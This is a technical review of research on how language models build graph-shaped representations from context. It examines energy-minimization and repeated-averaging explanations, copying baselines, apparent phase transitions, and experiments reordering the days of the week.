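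*Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (2022) shows that one term in the objective of VICReg, a method for training image models, is a Dirichlet energy. VICReg's designers added other terms to stop the representations from collapsing. If a language model minimizes energy as it reads, something in it must also prevent collapse, and Park and colleagues don't identify what.

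Yang and Hidenori Tanaka, who co-wrote the original paper, soon rejected energy minimization as the basic explanation. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) objected that it doesn't explain why a model would lower the energy. They also pointed out that the energy never reaches zero, although zero-energy layouts are easy to find. The second objection is weaker against the version in the theorem, where the minimum strengths keep the energy above zero, but the theorem doesn't explain those strengths. In their own theory, which a later section covers, the energy falls as a side effect of repeated averaging.

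The available measurements also suggest that the full layout is far from a minimum. On the scale that Kowalyshyn and colleagues used for their sixteen-word ring, the lowest possible score is 0.076, for a perfect circle with no variation in any other direction. The model's layout scored 0.828 after 1,400 words, much closer to the 1.07 expected from random placement. The theorem assumes a minimum, so it doesn't cover this layout, even though the ring is clear in the plot.

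Even a perfect match would identify only the layout, not the process that produced it, because different processes can produce the same layout. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for the circle that the months form in many models. The paper studies simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each month is, every row is therefore roughly the row above it shifted by one place.

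Every table with this property has the same eigenvectors, which are sines and cosines. The numbers in the table only determine how strong each sine-cosine pair is. If months appear together less often the further apart they are, and the frequency falls off smoothly, the slowest sine and cosine are the strongest, and the months form a circle in the first two components. This explanation doesn't involve minimizing an energy on a graph of the calendar.

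The ring experiment has this symmetry because the experimenters sample all neighboring pairs equally often. Any process that treats the ten words alike, apart from their places on the ring, will produce sines and cosines. If it also favors smooth patterns, the circle will come first. The ring's high cosines are therefore weak evidence that the model minimizes energy. Karkada and colleagues derived their result for vectors learned in training, so it doesn't by itself explain a layout that forms in context.

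The grid is less symmetric, because words at the edge have fewer neighbors than words in the middle, so a match there is less certain in advance. But minimization isn't needed to produce a grid either. In ICLR Blogposts' re-examination, averaging random vectors with their neighbors once was enough to make a grid appear in the first two components.

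## The abrupt improvement as context grows

Park and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at graph tracing rises slowly at first, then steeply past a certain context length. They interpreted this as a sudden change inside the model, similar to the abilities that appear as language models get larger, and argued that plain memorization could not explain it. The two phases are clear in their plots, but how sudden the change looks depends partly on how one draws it, and a model that copies imperfectly could produce similar curves.

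### Finding the transition point

The plots show rule-following accuracy against the number of words read, on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the context takes up the same width. On this scale, the curve is close to a shallow straight line at first and a steeper one later. Park and colleagues fit two joined line segments to the rise and take the point where they meet as the transition point. For the sixteen-word grid, the transition comes at about 26 words of context.

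The slope changes at this point, but accuracy doesn't jump. Park and colleagues compare the bend to a second-order phase transition in physics, where a quantity varies continuously but its rate of change does not. Their appendix describes the change in performance as discontinuous, which is true of the slope but not of the accuracy. Two line segments fitted to a curve will meet at a joint even if the curve bends gently, so the fit estimates where the steep part begins but can't show that the change is sudden.

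### Larger graphs

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on m×m grids of different sizes. The two phases appeared every time, and the transition came at longer contexts as the grid grew. The context length at the transition followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to m raised to a fixed exponent. They also found a power law for hexagonal lattices. For rings, they showed the same kind of bend over a range of sizes but didn't fit a scaling law.

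They describe a power law in m, "the number of nodes in the graph", but an m×m grid has m² nodes. This matters when comparing the result with a theory, because the exponent for the side length is twice the exponent for the number of words.

The power law also barely helps distinguish between the possible explanations. A walk of l words over a graph of n words visits each word l/n times on average, so three visits per word take about 3n words of context. Any explanation that requires a fixed number of visits to each word therefore predicts a transition point roughly proportional to n, or to m² on an m × m grid. The same is true if the model has to see a fixed share of the edges, because the number of edges grows almost in proportion to the number of words. Only an exponent far from 1 for n, or from 2 for m, would count against both kinds of explanation.

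Lepori and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for the representations. In seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt format, the layout best matched the graph at a longer context length for the 5×5 grid than for the 4×4 grid. The median ratio of these lengths was about 1.7, close to the 1.6 ratio of 25 words to 16. But the individual ratios ran from 0.3 for Gemma-3-4B to 8 for OLMo 2, so the agreement could easily be luck.

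### The memorization baselines

Park and colleagues considered the possibility that the model merely copies from its context. They imagined a perfect copier that scores 1 whenever the current word has already appeared, since whatever followed it then is a legal move, and 0 otherwise. To calculate its average score, they treated the l words of context as independent draws from the n words of the graph:

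p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

The fraction (n − 1)/n is the chance that a single draw misses the current word, and raising it to the power l gives the chance that all the draws miss it. A second baseline requires two earlier appearances, in case the model needs to see a word twice before it treats the word as part of a pattern. It subtracts the chance of exactly one appearance:

p₂ = p₁ − l × (1/n) × ((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹

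With 25 words in the graph and 50 in the context, the chance that a given word never appears is (24/25)⁵⁰ = 0.13, so p₁ is 0.87. The chance that it appears exactly once is 50 × (1/25) × (24/25)⁴⁹ = 0.27, so p₂ is 0.87 − 0.27 = 0.60.

Park and colleagues compared both baselines with the model's accuracy on a grid of 25 words and a ring of 50, and neither baseline matched the shape of the rise in accuracy. They also tested hexagonal lattices of 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, where the model was generally less accurate than either baseline. They suggested that the model might be using a different process.

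However, the baselines describe a copier that never fails. Suppose instead that each earlier appearance of the current word has only a one-in-four chance of producing a successful copy. Replacing 1/n with 1/(4n) in the first formula gives its score:

| Words read | Perfect copier, one appearance | Perfect copier, two appearances | Copier that succeeds one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
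| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

(All values are for a graph of 25 words.)

From 25 words on, the unreliable copier falls below both baselines until all three approach 1, even though it only copies. Llama-3.1-8B is far from a perfect copier, which by the first formula would reach 0.90 on the sixteen-word grid after 36 words. In ICLR Blogposts' re-examination, the model needed about 1,000 words, by which time an average word had appeared more than 60 times. The re-examination still attributes the model's accuracy to copying, because disabling the heads that copy lowered that accuracy sharply. A plausible reason for the slowness is that a word in ordinary text seldom has the same successor every time, so a single earlier example is weak evidence about what comes next.

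The assumption of independent draws causes a separate problem, because a walk tends to return to words it visited recently. On the 5×5 grid, a walk has a 31% chance of returning to the word it was at two steps earlier (one divided by the average degree, or 25/80). With independent draws, the chance that either of the two preceding words matches the current one is only 8%. In short contexts, a perfect copier would therefore do better on a real walk than the formula predicts.

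In longer contexts, the perfect copier must do worse than the formula predicts. It fails only when a word appears for the first time, which happens once for each of the 25 words, so a walk with fewer first appearances early on has more of them later. The model's shortfall in the slow phase is therefore probably larger than the plots suggest, while some of its shortfall at longer contexts may come from the formula.

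On the ring, the draws are close to independent, because the experimenters sample pairs at random. But the baseline overestimates how well copying would work there, because about half of the successors the model could copy come from the random steps between pairs. On a ring of 50 words, a model that copied all earlier successors of the current word with equal weight would put only 52% of its probability on true neighbors, however long the context. To do better, it would have to favor the successors that recur most often, or keep track of which word in a pair it is on.

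A simple strategy could also score higher than the baselines. On a walk, the word before the current one is always a neighbor, so a model that always predicted a step back would score 100% from the second word onward, even at words it had never seen before. It wouldn't need to remember anything about the graph. The slow phase shows that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't settle on this rule straight away, although a walk on the 4×4 grid steps back about a third of the time.

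Hosseini and colleagues tested for copying more directly in their experiment with Gemma-2-27B and a 6×6 grid. In one condition, the five-word test walk had already appeared once, near the start of the context. This should have helped a model that copies whole stretches, but the model's scores for the true neighbors changed by only 0.1 standard deviations. They concluded that the model was not relying solely on copying. But the experiment could hardly detect copying of single steps. The grid allows 120 different moves, counting both directions, so a context of 1,024 words contains each move about eight or nine times. The earlier appearance of the test walk adds just one more example of each of its four moves, which would hardly help a model that copies single steps.

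Their second test is harder to explain by memorization. They put four words with related meanings at each node of a hidden 4×4 grid, and each visit to a node showed one of its four words at random. They kept certain pairs of words from appearing in sequence, even though their nodes were neighbors. After about 2,000 words, the model still favored the neighboring node's words over others. Its preference was 2.2 standard deviations stronger than in a short context, compared with 2.7 for pairs that were not withheld. Strictly memorizing word pairs could not produce this result, but a looser kind of copying might, since an attention head that responds to earlier occurrences of "rain" could also respond to other words for weather.

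### How much depends on the axis and the score

The perfect copier also shows how a logarithmic axis can make a gradual curve look abrupt. For 25 words, its score rises by 0.48 over the first 16 words of context, by 0.25 over the next 16 and by 0.13 over the 16 after that, so on an ordinary axis the curve is steepest at the start and steadily flattens. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of context has the same width, the curve gets steeper, with the score rising by 0.04 between one word and two, 0.13 between four and eight, and 0.25 between 16 and 32. Fitting two line segments to this curve would produce a transition point, even though the copier works the same way throughout.

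The model's slow phase is real, but it is short in absolute terms. On a linear axis running to 1,400 words, the 26 words before the transition point would take up less than 2% of the width, and most of the rest would show a rise that gradually levels off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes a similar point about in-context learning in general, where accuracy follows a smooth S-shaped curve that should look sudden when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples.

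The choice of score also affects how abrupt the improvement looks. Rule-following accuracy is a probability, and probabilities change slowly near 0 and 1 even when evidence builds up steadily. Suppose the model's odds of a legal next word start at 1 to 256 and quadruple each time the context doubles. The probability then rises slowly at first and faster later, from 0.4% to 1.5%, 6%, 20%, 50% and 80%, even though the odds improve at the same rate throughout.

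Hosseini and colleagues used a score that avoids this effect. They reported a growing preference for true neighbors, measured as a gap between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They measured it at five context lengths, too few to locate a bend in the curve. The shortest, 64 tokens, is already well past the transition point for a 16-word grid, though perhaps not for a 36-word grid. Still, the result is what one would expect if the model gathers evidence gradually.

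Kowalyshyn and colleagues fit S-shaped curves to Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy instead of line segments. They define the transition as the point where accuracy is halfway between its starting and final values, which was near 200 words of context for their ring of sixteen words. Accuracy converged sooner on the ring than on the 4×4 grid, so the grid's halfway point presumably comes later. Park and colleagues' figure of 26 words for a grid of the same size marks where accuracy starts to climb. The definition alone can therefore change the estimated transition point by a factor of seven or more.

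Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute the ring's faster convergence to its simplicity, since it has 16 edges and the grid has 24. They argue that copying alone would not produce such a difference. But a walk on the ring steps back to the previous word half the time, compared with a third of the time on the grid, which could make copying more effective on the ring early on.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed a theory in which the vectors a model computes for a given word settle toward a fixed position as the context grows. After k words, the remaining distance is at most a constant divided by √k, so halving this limit takes four times as much context. The theory contains no threshold. The distance could still drop suddenly while staying under the limit, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

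### Connected pieces and percolation

Park and colleagues tentatively explain the bend using their energy account of the layout. If a graph is in several separate pieces, the patterns with the lowest energy depend only on which piece each word belongs to. Suppose four of the sixteen words are cut off from the other twelve, and each of the four has the value −3 while each of the twelve has the value 1. No edge joins words with different values, so the energy is zero, and the values add up to zero as required. This pattern would become the first principal component, and a plot would show two clumps along it.

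A graph in q disconnected pieces has q patterns with zero energy. One is the constant pattern, which PCA removes, and the other q − 1 only distinguish the pieces. With three or more pieces, these patterns take up both axes of the standard plot, so the plot doesn't show how words are arranged within a piece. If the model minimizes energy on the edges it has picked up so far, a recognizable layout can appear only once those edges connect most of the words.

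Percolation theory studies when this happens. Bond percolation starts with the nodes of a graph and no edges, then adds the edges in random order. At first, the nodes form many small clusters. Past a critical share of the edges, which is one half for an infinite square lattice, a single cluster contains a sizable part of the graph. The fraction of nodes in that cluster grows continuously from zero, with a sharp bend at the critical point. Park and colleagues likened the bend in their accuracy curves to this one.

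They call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, and in a small graph the bend blurs because chance strongly affects when the pieces join. They say a proper test of how the transition point scales would need graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100.

A more basic difficulty with percolation is that the edges a walk has crossed always form a single connected cluster, because every step starts from the word where the last one ended. The only words outside the cluster are those the walk hasn't reached yet. The plots by jackransome left those words out, so they covered a connected graph from the second word onward. Percolation could still apply if the model registers only some of the steps, since the registered edges might then be in separate pieces. Testing this would require finding out which edges the model has registered at each point, for example by measuring its accuracy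 separately for every pair of neighbors.

A ring is a poor candidate for percolation, even though sampling pairs on it creates separate pieces. Removing any two edges cuts a ring in two, so a large ring stays fragmented until almost every edge is present. For a ring of 50 words, it takes 175 random pairs on average, or 350 words of context, before at most one edge is missing. If the bend comes from percolation, it should therefore appear at a much higher share of edges seen on a ring than on a grid. The random steps between pairs complicate this prediction, because the model can't distinguish them from real edges at first, and they would join the pieces sooner.

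The layout also seems to appear some time after the graph is connected. A walk on a ring of sixteen words takes 120 steps on average to visit every word, yet Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw only part of the ring after 200 words. On the 4×4 grid, a 200-word context contains each move about four times on average, and the re-examination lists the grid's late appearance as something its account does not explain. Connectedness may be necessary for a clear layout, but it doesn't appear to be sufficient.

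### Models with grown and looped layers

Kapl and colleagues measured the curves in models they had trained themselves, which let them compare architectures. Their baselines were ordinary transformers with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. They compared these with depth-grown models, which begin training with four layers and repeatedly duplicate a block of four until they reach full depth. The copies then train independently. They also trained looped models, which run the text through the same block of layers twice. The largest looped model has 28 distinct layers, eight of which run twice, to match the baseline's 36.

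For graph tracing, they used 3×3 and 4×4 grids labeled with common nouns. In each of 200 trials, they placed the words at random and generated one walk from every starting word. All models of a given size received the same walks. They plotted rule-following accuracy on a logarithmic axis, up to 2,048 words for the two smaller sizes and 4,096 for the largest.

Kapl and colleagues also plot reference lines for copying, which improve on the earlier baselines. They counted how often the current word in the actual walks had already appeared and been followed by another word, at least once or at least twice, rather than assuming independent draws. The lines therefore account for a walk's tendency to stay in one part of the graph. They present the lines as showing when copying becomes possible, and note that these are not upper limits on what a model can learn about the graph.

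The researchers base none of their stated conclusions on the grid curves. Their evidence about architecture comes from other tests, in which grown and looped models gained more from context than the baselines did. On long web documents, the 3-billion-parameter grown and looped models both started out worse than the baseline at predicting the next token. The grown model caught up at around the thousandth token and then did better than the baseline, while the looped model narrowed the gap but never caught up.

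Of these tests, the one most similar to graph tracing used much smaller models and artificial languages. Each language was defined by a small network of states with a symbol on every link, and its strings came from random walks through the network. The models had to work out an unfamiliar language from the strings in their context. Grown and looped models predicted the legal next symbols better than an ordinary model, and their advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string.

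Kapl and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown 3-billion-parameter model descended from two heads in the original four layers. Disabling many induction heads harmed the grown and looped models' use of context more than the baseline's. If copying drives graph tracing, these models' accuracy should start rising at shorter contexts, or at least end up higher.

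The grid curves could provide only a rough test of this, because Kapl and colleagues trained each language model once. The error bands reflect differences between trials, so they don't show whether a second training run of the same design would give the same curve. Comparing sizes is even harder because the 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion ones on 419 billion and the smallest on 210 billion. The largest models also trained on a different mixture of text. A transition that came earlier or later in them could reflect any of these differences.

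## When pretrained meaning resists: the days of the week

Unlike the words in the experiments so far, the days of the week have a natural order that the context can contradict. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order on a ring and showed Llama-3.1-8B pairs of neighbors. The model learned to predict neighbors on the new ring, but the calendar order remained the most prominent pattern in its representations of the days. A later study of larger models found that the new order dominated, but it gave the models that order as a rule and measured the representations at a different point in the text.

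### The calendar circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models place the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. The days formed a circle in the plot for one group, and the months formed a circle in the plot for another.

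Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, about as many as guessing would, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. The researchers also replaced one day's position on the circle with another's in Mistral and Llama, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector.

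They also found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

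In the same study, Gupta and colleagues tested how ordinary text affects this arrangement. They took 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the excerpt moved the representations of all seven days together but didn't rotate them around the circle. To match a ring in a different order, the representations would have to move relative to one another.

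### Seven days on a new ring

Park and colleagues sampled random pairs of neighbors from the new ring, as they had for the ring of fruits and vegetables. In the ring they plotted, no two neighbors are consecutive days of the week. Only 23 of the 360 possible rings of seven days have this property, so this ring conflicted with the calendar more than a typical random order would.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle. Lines drawn between neighbors on the new ring crossed the circle and formed a star. The third and fourth components showed the new ring. So the structure from the context was present, but it accounted for less of the variation among the seven vectors than the calendar did.

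The week's symmetry, like that of the months, allows faster circular patterns alongside the familiar circle, which may complicate the interpretation. The next smoothest pattern goes around twice in a week, which puts Monday next to Thursday and Friday. A new ring that linked days three apart would match this pattern exactly, so it could appear in components 3 and 4 even if the context had no effect. A ring that linked days two apart would match the fastest pattern, which would probably appear in components 5 and 6. Most of the 23 rings match neither pattern.

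Park and colleagues calculated Dirichlet energy on the new ring as the context grew, separately for components 1 and 2 and for components 3 and 4. The energy fell only in components 3 and 4, where the new ring appears. A pattern left over from pretraining would not by itself produce this fall, although the points drawing closer together could.

### What an energy minimizer would do

The weekday result is hard to reconcile with energy minimization. A new ring that links days two apart runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. The lowest-energy drawing spaces the days evenly around a circle in this order, with neighbors 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. The earlier formula for rings gives each coordinate of unit length an energy of 2 − 2 cos 51.4° = 0.753.

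Monday and Wednesday are two places apart on the calendar circle, or 102.9 degrees. Every edge of the new ring spans this angle, so each coordinate of the calendar circle has an energy of 2 − 2 cos 102.9° = 2.445.

| Layout of the seven days | Energy on the calendar ring | Energy on the new ring |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in calendar order | 0.753 | 2.445 |
| Circle in the new order | 3.802 | 0.753 |

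(Energies are per unit-length coordinate and count each edge once.)

A random pattern whose values add up to zero has an average energy of 2.333 on the new ring, so the calendar circle fits this graph slightly worse than a random arrangement does.

Suppose the calendar circle has a strength of 2 along each of its two directions and the new circle has a strength of 1 along each of its two. Energy grows with the square of strength, so the total is 2 × 4 × 2.445 + 2 × 1 × 0.753 = 21.1. Swapping the two strengths would keep the overall spread the same and cut the energy to 2 × 4 × 0.753 + 2 × 1 × 2.445 = 10.9. Minimizing energy alone would therefore put the new circle in components 1 and 2 and the calendar circle in components 3 and 4, but Park and colleagues observed the reverse.

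The hypothesis could still hold if the minimization applies only to directions that pretraining hasn't already used. But this would need an explanation of how the model keeps the calendar directions from changing, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### The new order takes over the predictions

Llama-3.1-8B's predictions changed more completely than its representations. With little context, the model mostly followed the calendar order of the days. This tendency fell sharply as more pairs appeared, then more slowly, while the probability of neighbors on the new ring rose. With enough context, the model predicted those neighbors well.

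The slow part of the decline could occur even if the calendar order no longer affected the predictions. A model that ignored that order and gave all seven days equal probability would still give a day's two calendar neighbors 2/7 of the total, or 29%. That share would fall further as the model learned the new ring, where no day is next to either of its calendar neighbors.

The probability given to the calendar neighbors would not have to reach zero, because the steps between sampled pairs are random. A model that copied all earlier successors of the current day with equal weight would give 64% of its probability to the new neighbors and 14% to the calendar neighbors. The early drop could therefore occur because the model stopped using the calendar order, and the later decline because it was learning the new one.

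The experiment also shows why the most visible pattern in a plot is a poor guide to what controls the output. How strongly later layers respond to a direction need not match how much the representations vary along it, so a new structure can determine the predictions while an older one dominates the plot. The ring in components 3 and 4 may not determine the predictions, though, since the model could also get the right answers by copying from the context.

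### Why unrelated words behave differently

The calendar circle was still dominant at layer 21, about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas the new ring replaced the pretrained layout of the fruits and vegetables in later layers. The comparison is not exact, because the clearest fruit ring came from layer 26, and the calendar circle might also have weakened by then. Yang and colleagues later proposed that repeated averaging gradually removes original meaning as context and depth increase, so whether the calendar circle eventually fades matters for their theory.

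The ranking of the components may also exaggerate how strongly the weekdays resist. Suppose seven unrelated words have one unit of variance in each of the six directions in which seven points can vary. If the context adds a ring with two units of variance in each of two of these directions, those two have three units each and become components 1 and 2.

Weekdays start with more of their variance in the calendar circle. If each of the circle's two directions has 2.5 units and each of the other four has 0.25, the total is the same six. Adding the same new ring to two of the weaker directions raises each to 2.25 units, so they become components 3 and 4. The context adds the same amount of structure in both cases, but the standard plot shows it only for the unrelated words. These numbers are made up, but they show that one would need to measure the new ring's size, as well as its rank, to tell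 whether context moves weekdays less than other words.

### A stated rule instead of example pairs

The closest follow-up is *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity. David and Fomin told models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the only valid order, and asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. They read the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, three-quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged them for each day over many differently worded questions.

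The score is the rank correlation between the distances between the days' representations in the model and the distances around a given ring. It uses all dimensions rather than a chosen pair of components. In Gemma-31B, averaged over ten random orders, the days scored 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the calendar order. Months and clock hours gave similar results. The imposed order still dominated when the prompt only mentioned a day or put it in a short story.

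In the two largest models, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the strength of the pretrained order had little effect on how well the models adopted the imposed order. Without a rule, days, months and hours scored about 0.6–0.8 for their natural rings, and the signs of the zodiac scored about 0.3. Musical notes scored below zero because the models arrange them by pitch along a line. The imposed order scored high for all five sets of words.

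Model size mattered much more. In Qwen-9B, the calendar scored 0.33 higher than the imposed order. The instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the imposed order, even though the same model family formed a new ring from Park and colleagues' example pairs. The larger models, Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, also always correctly named the next day in the new order, while less capable models reverted to the calendar.

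David and Fomin attribute the difference from Park and colleagues' result to their use of a rule and to where they read the vectors. Their measurements support the second explanation. In Gemma-31B, the vectors at the day tokens still followed the calendar even with the rule in the prompt, but by the end of the sentence the vectors followed the imposed order. Park and colleagues averaged vectors at the day tokens, so both experiments found the calendar order there.

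Another test supports the view that a day's vector identifies the day while the context supplies the order. David and Fomin replaced the vector of the day in the question with that of another day. Gemma-31B then named the day that follows the substituted one in whichever order the prompt specified. David and Fomin acknowledge that this doesn't show that the ring-shaped layout carries the information.

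Rules can also immediately change how a model uses single words, but the change is fragile. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs from 30 words. In their example, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and cut that of the normal answer from 18% to 2%.

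A single later sentence that used "mouse" normally reversed the preference. Without an instruction, an odd sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs" had almost no effect. One example of unusual usage is evidently weak evidence for a new meaning, which fits the large number of pairs that models need in graph tracing. Goworek and Dubossarsky measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether the words' representations moved.

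### Number of examples, word choice and what remains untested

Examples also compete with pretrained meaning when their labels are reversed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews labeled negative. After eight examples, the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B followed the reversed labels on about 52% of movie reviews. For news topics, where the examples permuted four labels, it followed the permuted labels only 21% of the time.

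Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't override the meanings of labels is broader than the evidence supports. Without examples, the model labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly, so eight reversed examples had removed nearly all of its preference for the normal meaning. The effect was also still growing with the number of examples. Eight may be too few, since the new order in the weekday experiment became dominant only after a much longer run of evidence.

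There is less evidence on whether the representations of related words are harder to rearrange than those of unrelated words. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models learned a concept less well alongside highly related concepts (57.5%) than alongside weakly related ones (75.9%). These models learned through further training, which changes the weights, so the result is only suggestive about learning from context.

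The graph-tracing studies don't settle the matter. Lepori and colleagues used only unrelated words, so they didn't test the weekday conflict in their larger models. Kapl and colleagues labeled their grids with the 64 nouns that had the lowest numbers in the model's vocabulary, a rough sign that a word is common. Their curves therefore can't show whether rarer words, whose meanings are less firmly established, would adapt sooner. Hosseini and colleagues used related words but placed them at the same node, where their meanings agreed with the graph.

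None of these experiments varies relatedness or frequency while keeping the graph, model, layer and context length fixed. Comparing weekdays with seven unrelated words on the same ring would show how much of the resistance comes from meaning. Repeating Park and colleagues' example pairs in models of several sizes would show whether calendar order also becomes less dominant in larger models when no rule is stated. David and Fomin changed the reading position and the form of the evidence together. Following the pairs with a question and measuring the vectors at both the day and the end of the question would help separate the two effects.

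## The second explanation, July 2025: repeated averaging over neighbors

Attention heads take weighted averages of vectors. In July 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed that this averaging alone could produce the layout, without the model needing to compute or minimize an energy. If every layer averages each word's vector with those of its neighbors on the graph, differences between neighbors shrink from layer to layer. The low-frequency part, which changes slowly across the graph, lasts longest and looks like a drawing of the graph. They proved this for a simplified transformer, under assumptions that real models only partly meet.

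The paper calls this process double convergence. Within a layer, the vectors for all occurrences of a word converge toward one vector as the context grows. Across layers, these converged vectors move toward a layout that reflects the graph.

### Settling within a layer

The theory assumes a sequence that lists every word once and then follows a random walk. Let vₖ be the vector at position k in some layer, and let xₖ be the word there. The vectors settle if each word x has a fixed vector z(x), which Yang and colleagues call its latent representation, such that

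‖vₖ − z(xₖ)‖ ≤ γ/√k

for some constant γ. Late in the context, two occurrences of "apple" would then have nearly the same vector, whatever came just before them.

By the first theorem, an attention head preserves this property if it meets three conditions. At word x, it attends only to words in a set f(x) that depends on x. It divides its weight among those words roughly in proportion to how often each has appeared, and it doesn't concentrate on early positions. Its output then settles toward an average:

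z′(x) = Σ π(y) z(y) / Σ π(y), with both sums over the words y in f(x)

Here π(y) is the share of the walk's visits to y, which is proportional to y's degree. In the arrangement shown earlier, "bird" has the neighbors "apple", "milk" and "opera", with degrees 2, 3 and 4. A head that attends to the neighbors of "bird" would output the sum of 2/9 of the vector for "apple", 3/9 of the vector for "milk" and 4/9 of the vector for "opera".

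The proof is difficult mainly because the head also averages over old vectors, which had not yet settled when the layer below computed them. If the head weights all positions evenly, these vectors add limited error. The average of 1/√j over the first 100 positions is 0.186, a little under twice its value of 0.1 at position 100. The remaining error comes from the walk, because the shares of visits take time to approach π. The theory may therefore explain why the grid appears so late in the context, as ICLR Blogposts' re-examination acknowledges.

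But the bound is too loose to predict when the grid should appear. The part carried over from the layer below at least doubles with every attention step, before counting the feed-forward layers. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, while √k is only 37 at 1,400 words. The theorem therefore guarantees settling only in the limit of very long contexts, though actual distances may be far smaller than the bound.

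### Four kinds of attention

To follow the vectors across layers, Yang and colleagues assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds:

| Kind | Positions that receive the weight | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Occurrences of the same word | The word's own settled vector |
| Neighbor | All occurrences of the word's neighbors | The average of the neighbors, weighted by visits |
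| Uniform | All positions | The average of all the words |
| Sink | The first position only | One fixed vector |

With weights a, b, o and t that add up to 1, the settled vector for word x becomes

z′(x) = a z(x) + b Σ (wₓᵧ/dₓ) z(y) + o Σ π(y) z(y) + t v₁

The sums run over all words y, and v₁ is the vector at the first position. The edge weight wₓᵧ is Aₓᵧ π(x) π(y), which is zero unless x and y are neighbors, and dₓ is the sum of the weights at x. The last two terms are the same for every word, so they move the whole layout without changing its shape, and PCA removes them. Only the self and neighbor terms change the words' relative positions.

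The second theorem concerns repeated use of this step. Split the variation among the words into the few patterns that averaging preserves best, leaving out the constant one, and all the others. Call the sizes of these two parts S and R. As the context length n and then the number of layers L go to infinity,

lim (L → ∞) lim (n → ∞) R/S = 0

The preserved patterns are the low-frequency ones, provided that the self term is large enough. (Without it, a pattern that alternates between positive and negative along the ring would flip its sign at every layer and never shrink.)

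Feed-forward layers come between the averaging steps. The theorem still holds if these layers stretch the space, as long as they don't magnify the fast patterns relative to the slow ones by more than averaging shrinks them.

### Ten layers on a ring

Suppose that, on the ring of ten words, half of each word's attention goes to itself and half to its two neighbors, ignoring the feed-forward layers. The two neighbors get equal weight because all words on a ring have the same degree. If word j has the value cos(36° × j), then word 0 has the value 1 and its neighbors both have 0.809. After one layer, the value of word 0 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.809 = 0.905. Every word's value is multiplied by this same factor, so the pattern keeps its shape but shrinks by about a tenth.

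A pattern that goes around m times has the factor 0.5 + 0.5 cos(36° × m):

| Times around the ring | Factor per layer | Size after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.095 | almost 0 |
| 5 (alternating) | 0 | 0 |

If all the patterns start at the same size, the second is about 4% as large as the first after ten layers. By then, little remains except the constant and the circle formed by the slowest cosine and sine.

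Averaging only combines the original word vectors, so it adds no new directions. The direction that carries the cosine pattern is a weighted sum of those vectors, and the weights depend on where each word is on the ring. If the same words change places, the sum changes and the circle lies in a different plane. This would explain why the plane changed in jackransome's runs when the words swapped places.

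### What residual connections change

The main model omits residual connections, so its layers replace each vector instead of adding to it. Yang and colleagues treat residual connections in an appendix, where they amount to adding 1 to the self weight. They note that this slows convergence without preventing it. How much it slows depends on how attention is divided. On the ring, the second pattern would shrink relative to the first as follows:

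| Setting | After 10 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connection, half self and half neighbor | 4% | 0.003% |
| Residual connection, same attention | 24% | 1% |
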